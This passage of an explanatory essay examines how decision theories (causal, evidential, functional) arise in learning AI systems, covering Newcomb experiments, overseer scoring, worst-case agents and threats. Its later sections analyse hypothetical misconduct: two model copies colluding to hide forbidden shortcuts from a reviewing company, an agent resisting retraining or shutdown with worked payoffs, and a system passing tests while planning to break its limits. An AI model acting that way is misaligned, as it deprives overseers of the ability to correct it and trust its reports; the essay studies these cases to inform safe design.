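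Bell and colleagues apply the same idea to Newcomb's problem. Their learner estimates the average reward from each act and mostly chooses the act with the higher estimate. The predictor knows how often the learner takes one box, but not which act it will choose on a particular occasion. If the learner takes one box with frequency p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. When the box is full, the reward is 10 for taking one box and 15 for taking both. When it is empty, the reward is 0 for taking one box and 5 for taking both.

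- One-boxing averages 10p.
- Two-boxing averages 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5.
- The whole policy averages p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| How often the learner takes one box | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts in the top row and occasionally tries two-boxing finds that it pays 5 more, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often. Two-boxing still pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so the learner keeps shifting toward it until it always takes both boxes, and its average payoff falls from 10 to 5.

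Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is among the best available given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate, that it keeps trying every act, and that it increasingly chooses the act that looks best. A learner that stopped experimenting could keep taking one box, but only because it no longer checked the alternative.

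Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and Death knows how often the learner goes to each city but can't foresee a particular trip. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to each city half the time, for an average of 5. But a common type of learner always takes the act with the higher estimated value, apart from rare experiments. While it mostly goes to Damascus, Death is usually there too, so Aleppo comes to look better. The learner then switches to Aleppo, Death follows, and the cycle repeats. Learners that shift more gradually between acts with similar estimates can do better. When Bell and colleagues raised the reward for meeting Death in Aleppo to 5, the best policy was to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and a learner of this kind reliably found it as long as it reduced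 its experimenting slowly enough. They also constructed a problem in which even these learners fail to settle.

The choice an ordinary learner comes to prefer depends heavily on the details of the prediction. If the predictor instead foresees each act with 90% accuracy, one-boxing averages 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, so the learner comes to prefer one box. This may be why Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that standard learning algorithms reached the choice with the highest expected utility. A learner that assigns values to whole policies instead of acts can also learn to one-box in Bell and colleagues' version, because the payoffs in the last column of the table favor one-boxing.

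Bell and colleagues' proofs cover fairly simple learners, not the methods companies commonly use to train language models. A recent experiment with a language model is consistent with the proofs, though. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that after reinforcement learning in these games, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory, in 1,000 samples. The training changed both how the model played and how it answered an abstract philosophical question. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of game, but it suggests that developers can change a system's decision theory without intending to.

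### When an overseer gives the rewards

Oesterheld asks which decision theory an AI will follow if an overseer (a person or another program) scores each of its actions and the AI tries to get the highest score. His answer depends on what the overseer sees before scoring the action.

Suppose the AI faces Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, and the overseer scores it afterwards by the money it received. The AI's choice then depends on its own decision theory. An AI that uses evidential decision theory expects a higher score from taking one box, while an AI that uses causal decision theory expects a higher score from taking both.

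Now suppose the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate the payoff. An overseer who uses ordinary conditional probabilities scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The AI's act causes its score, so even a causal AI takes one box. If the overseer uses causal probabilities instead, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, and even an evidential AI takes both boxes.

An overseer who believes in CDT agrees that a system that has just taken one box has probably won a million, so that is her honest estimate of how well it did. But if she gives that score, she teaches the system to take one box. To teach it the behaviour she considers rational, she has to give scores she doesn't believe are accurate.

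Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's judgement to prevail should have her score the act before she sees its result, although this makes the scores less accurate and may slow the AI's learning. If she sees both the act and the result, developers need to consider both her decision theory and the AI's. His analysis covers single decisions by an AI that already understands its situation, so it doesn't predict what a system will learn over a long course of training.

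### Planning for the worst case

A designer can build an agent that compares policies directly, instead of hoping that a learner will find the best one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents whose world is too complicated for them to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, and otherwise keeps a set of possibilities and judges each policy by the worst of them. The causal buyer who refused both of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes also planned for the worst case, but the infra-Bayesian agent lets the prediction vary with its policy.

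In one Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. With these prizes, one-boxing earns more on average when the predictor's accuracy is above Lewis's threshold of 55%. At 90% accuracy, for example, one-boxing earns an average of $9 and two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below 55% accuracy and only the opaque box above it.

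Aryal and colleagues told the agent all the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depended on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. They say it chose one box for the right reason, unlike an evidential agent, which also chooses one box. But they built the agent to choose by comparing policies. A causal theorist would reject that method, and the experiment gives her no new reason to accept it.

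Another of their experiments tests the pessimism itself. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In a risky world, the 70% lever also sometimes subtracts 1,000. Unlike the ordinary Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. "Regret" in the table is how much lower an agent's expected reward was than that of an agent that knew which world it was in and followed the best policy.

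| How often the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The pessimistic agent does far better than a Bayesian who badly underestimates the danger, but no better than one whose estimate is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times as high. That much regret could be acceptable when a mistake would be catastrophic, but too high for a system that people expect to be useful every day. These results come from tiny problems with a handful of outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues have not yet extended the method to larger ones.

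### Cooperation between copies

Copies that can trust each other could avoid a good deal of waste, for example when two delivery robots both want to use a narrow passage. Kundu and colleagues support this with a theorem. They define similarity as the chance that if one agent changes its strategy, another will change its own in the same way. When similarity is high, each agent in a stable outcome of their model gets almost as much as it could if everyone acted alike. At 95% similarity, an agent in a symmetric two-player game falls short of that amount by at most 5% of the range of its possible payoffs. With ten players, the shortfall could reach 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37% of that range.

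But people don't always want AI systems to cooperate with each other. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work, and each copy has taken a forbidden shortcut. If the payoffs by the copies' own standards are the same as before, they face another prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping quiet is cooperating and reporting the other is defecting. The company, like the police in the original story, wants both to defect. Two causal agents would report each other, while two evidential or functional agents that knew they were copies would keep quiet.

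This argument for CDT is real but limited. If the copies meet repeatedly, a causal agent may also keep quiet to avoid retaliation. And if it can foresee the arrangement and rewrite itself before anyone copies it, under CDT it should become an agent that keeps quiet, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example. The company can do more by changing the situation, for example by raising the reward for reporting or using a reviewer that is less like the author. With these payoffs, an evidential agent reports if the chance that the other will make the same choice is below 75%. A reviewer from another developer might be different enough, though the similarities between companies' models make that uncertain.

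Cooperation between copies doesn't imply kindness to anyone else. Soares and Fallenstein stress in a note that their agent doesn't care how its opponent fares. It cooperates because both copies must get the same payoff and it prefers 2 to 1. The same reasoning gives an AI a reason to help people only when their actions depend on its decision procedure, as when programmers can predict what it will do and will respond in kind. If people can't predict it, or can no longer help or harm it, FDT gives a selfish AI no reason to treat them well. An AI that cares about people has a reason to help them under any of the theories.

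### Threats and legitimate pressure

An AI that controls money or machinery will attract blackmailers, and some of them may have its code. Refusing to pay blackmailers who can predict it well also protects its owners. Of the three theories, only FDT recommends refusing once a threat has arrived.

FDT may also make an AI better at keeping its side of a bargain. Suppose developers will release a system only if they expect it to keep obeying certain limits, and they can predict its behavior accurately. After its release, a selfish causal agent has the same reason to break those limits as the rescued hitchhiker has to keep her $1,000. An FDT agent obeys them because having that policy got it released. But if it could pass the developers' tests whatever it planned to do later, FDT would give it no reason to keep the bargain.

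A developer's demand can look like a threat to an AI. Suppose developers tell a system to accept retraining or be switched off, and the system counts retraining as a loss of 20 and being switched off as a loss of 100. CDT recommends accepting because retraining is the smaller loss. FDT also takes into account how the developers choose which systems to confront. Suppose they confront every system that they expect to accept, but only 10% of those that they expect to resist, because a fight is expensive. Accepting then has an expected loss of 20, and resisting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so an FDT agent resists. If the developers confronted 30% of the systems they expected to resist, the expected loss from resisting would be 30 and the agent would accept.

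Developers can remove this incentive by making the same demand of every system and enforcing it however they expect the system to respond. This is hard when the system earns a lot of money or competitors are less strict. Developers also can't rely on an AI to recognise legitimate pressure by comparing it with what would otherwise have happened, because the AI may assume it would have kept running unchanged, while its developers think it was only ever running with their permission.

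With CDT, the system would be easier to correct in this example, but it would also give in to a thief who made the same demand. Under any of the theories, an AI would treat a developer and a thief alike unless its goals gave it a reason not to. An AI that wanted its developers to be able to correct it wouldn't count retraining as a loss, and could still refuse to pay blackmailers. The choice of goals is therefore more important for safety than the choice of decision theory, although a system whose goals were slightly wrong might resist correction more effectively with FDT than with CDT.

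### A theory to understand or a part to install

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise account of what a good decision is, so that people could judge whether the rough methods in a real system approximate it. They say they weren't directly looking for practical algorithms. Discussions of this question can nonetheless give the impression that engineers will one day pick a decision theory from a list and install it.

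They think testing can't replace this kind of understanding, and give the example of an automated design process that was supposed to evolve an oscillating circuit. It instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The result passed the test in a way nobody had intended. An advanced AI may likewise meet situations its developers never imagined, including some in which others predict it.

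The theory is unfinished. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this, writes 1 and gets $1. Its skill at prediction makes it easy to exploit, as it does for drivers in Chicken. A criminal could exploit an AI that people depend on in the same way.

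Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. A commentator who favours FDT complained that the document doesn't explicitly discuss the theory. Leaving it out is defensible while the theory has such gaps, but it doesn't make a model neutral, because the model still picks up decision-making habits from its training, as Kimi did.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if nobody solves these problems before much more capable systems arrive. Developers could ask an AI to work out which decision theory people would want if they had more time to think. But they would first have to trust the AI's existing decision procedure enough to let it make this choice.
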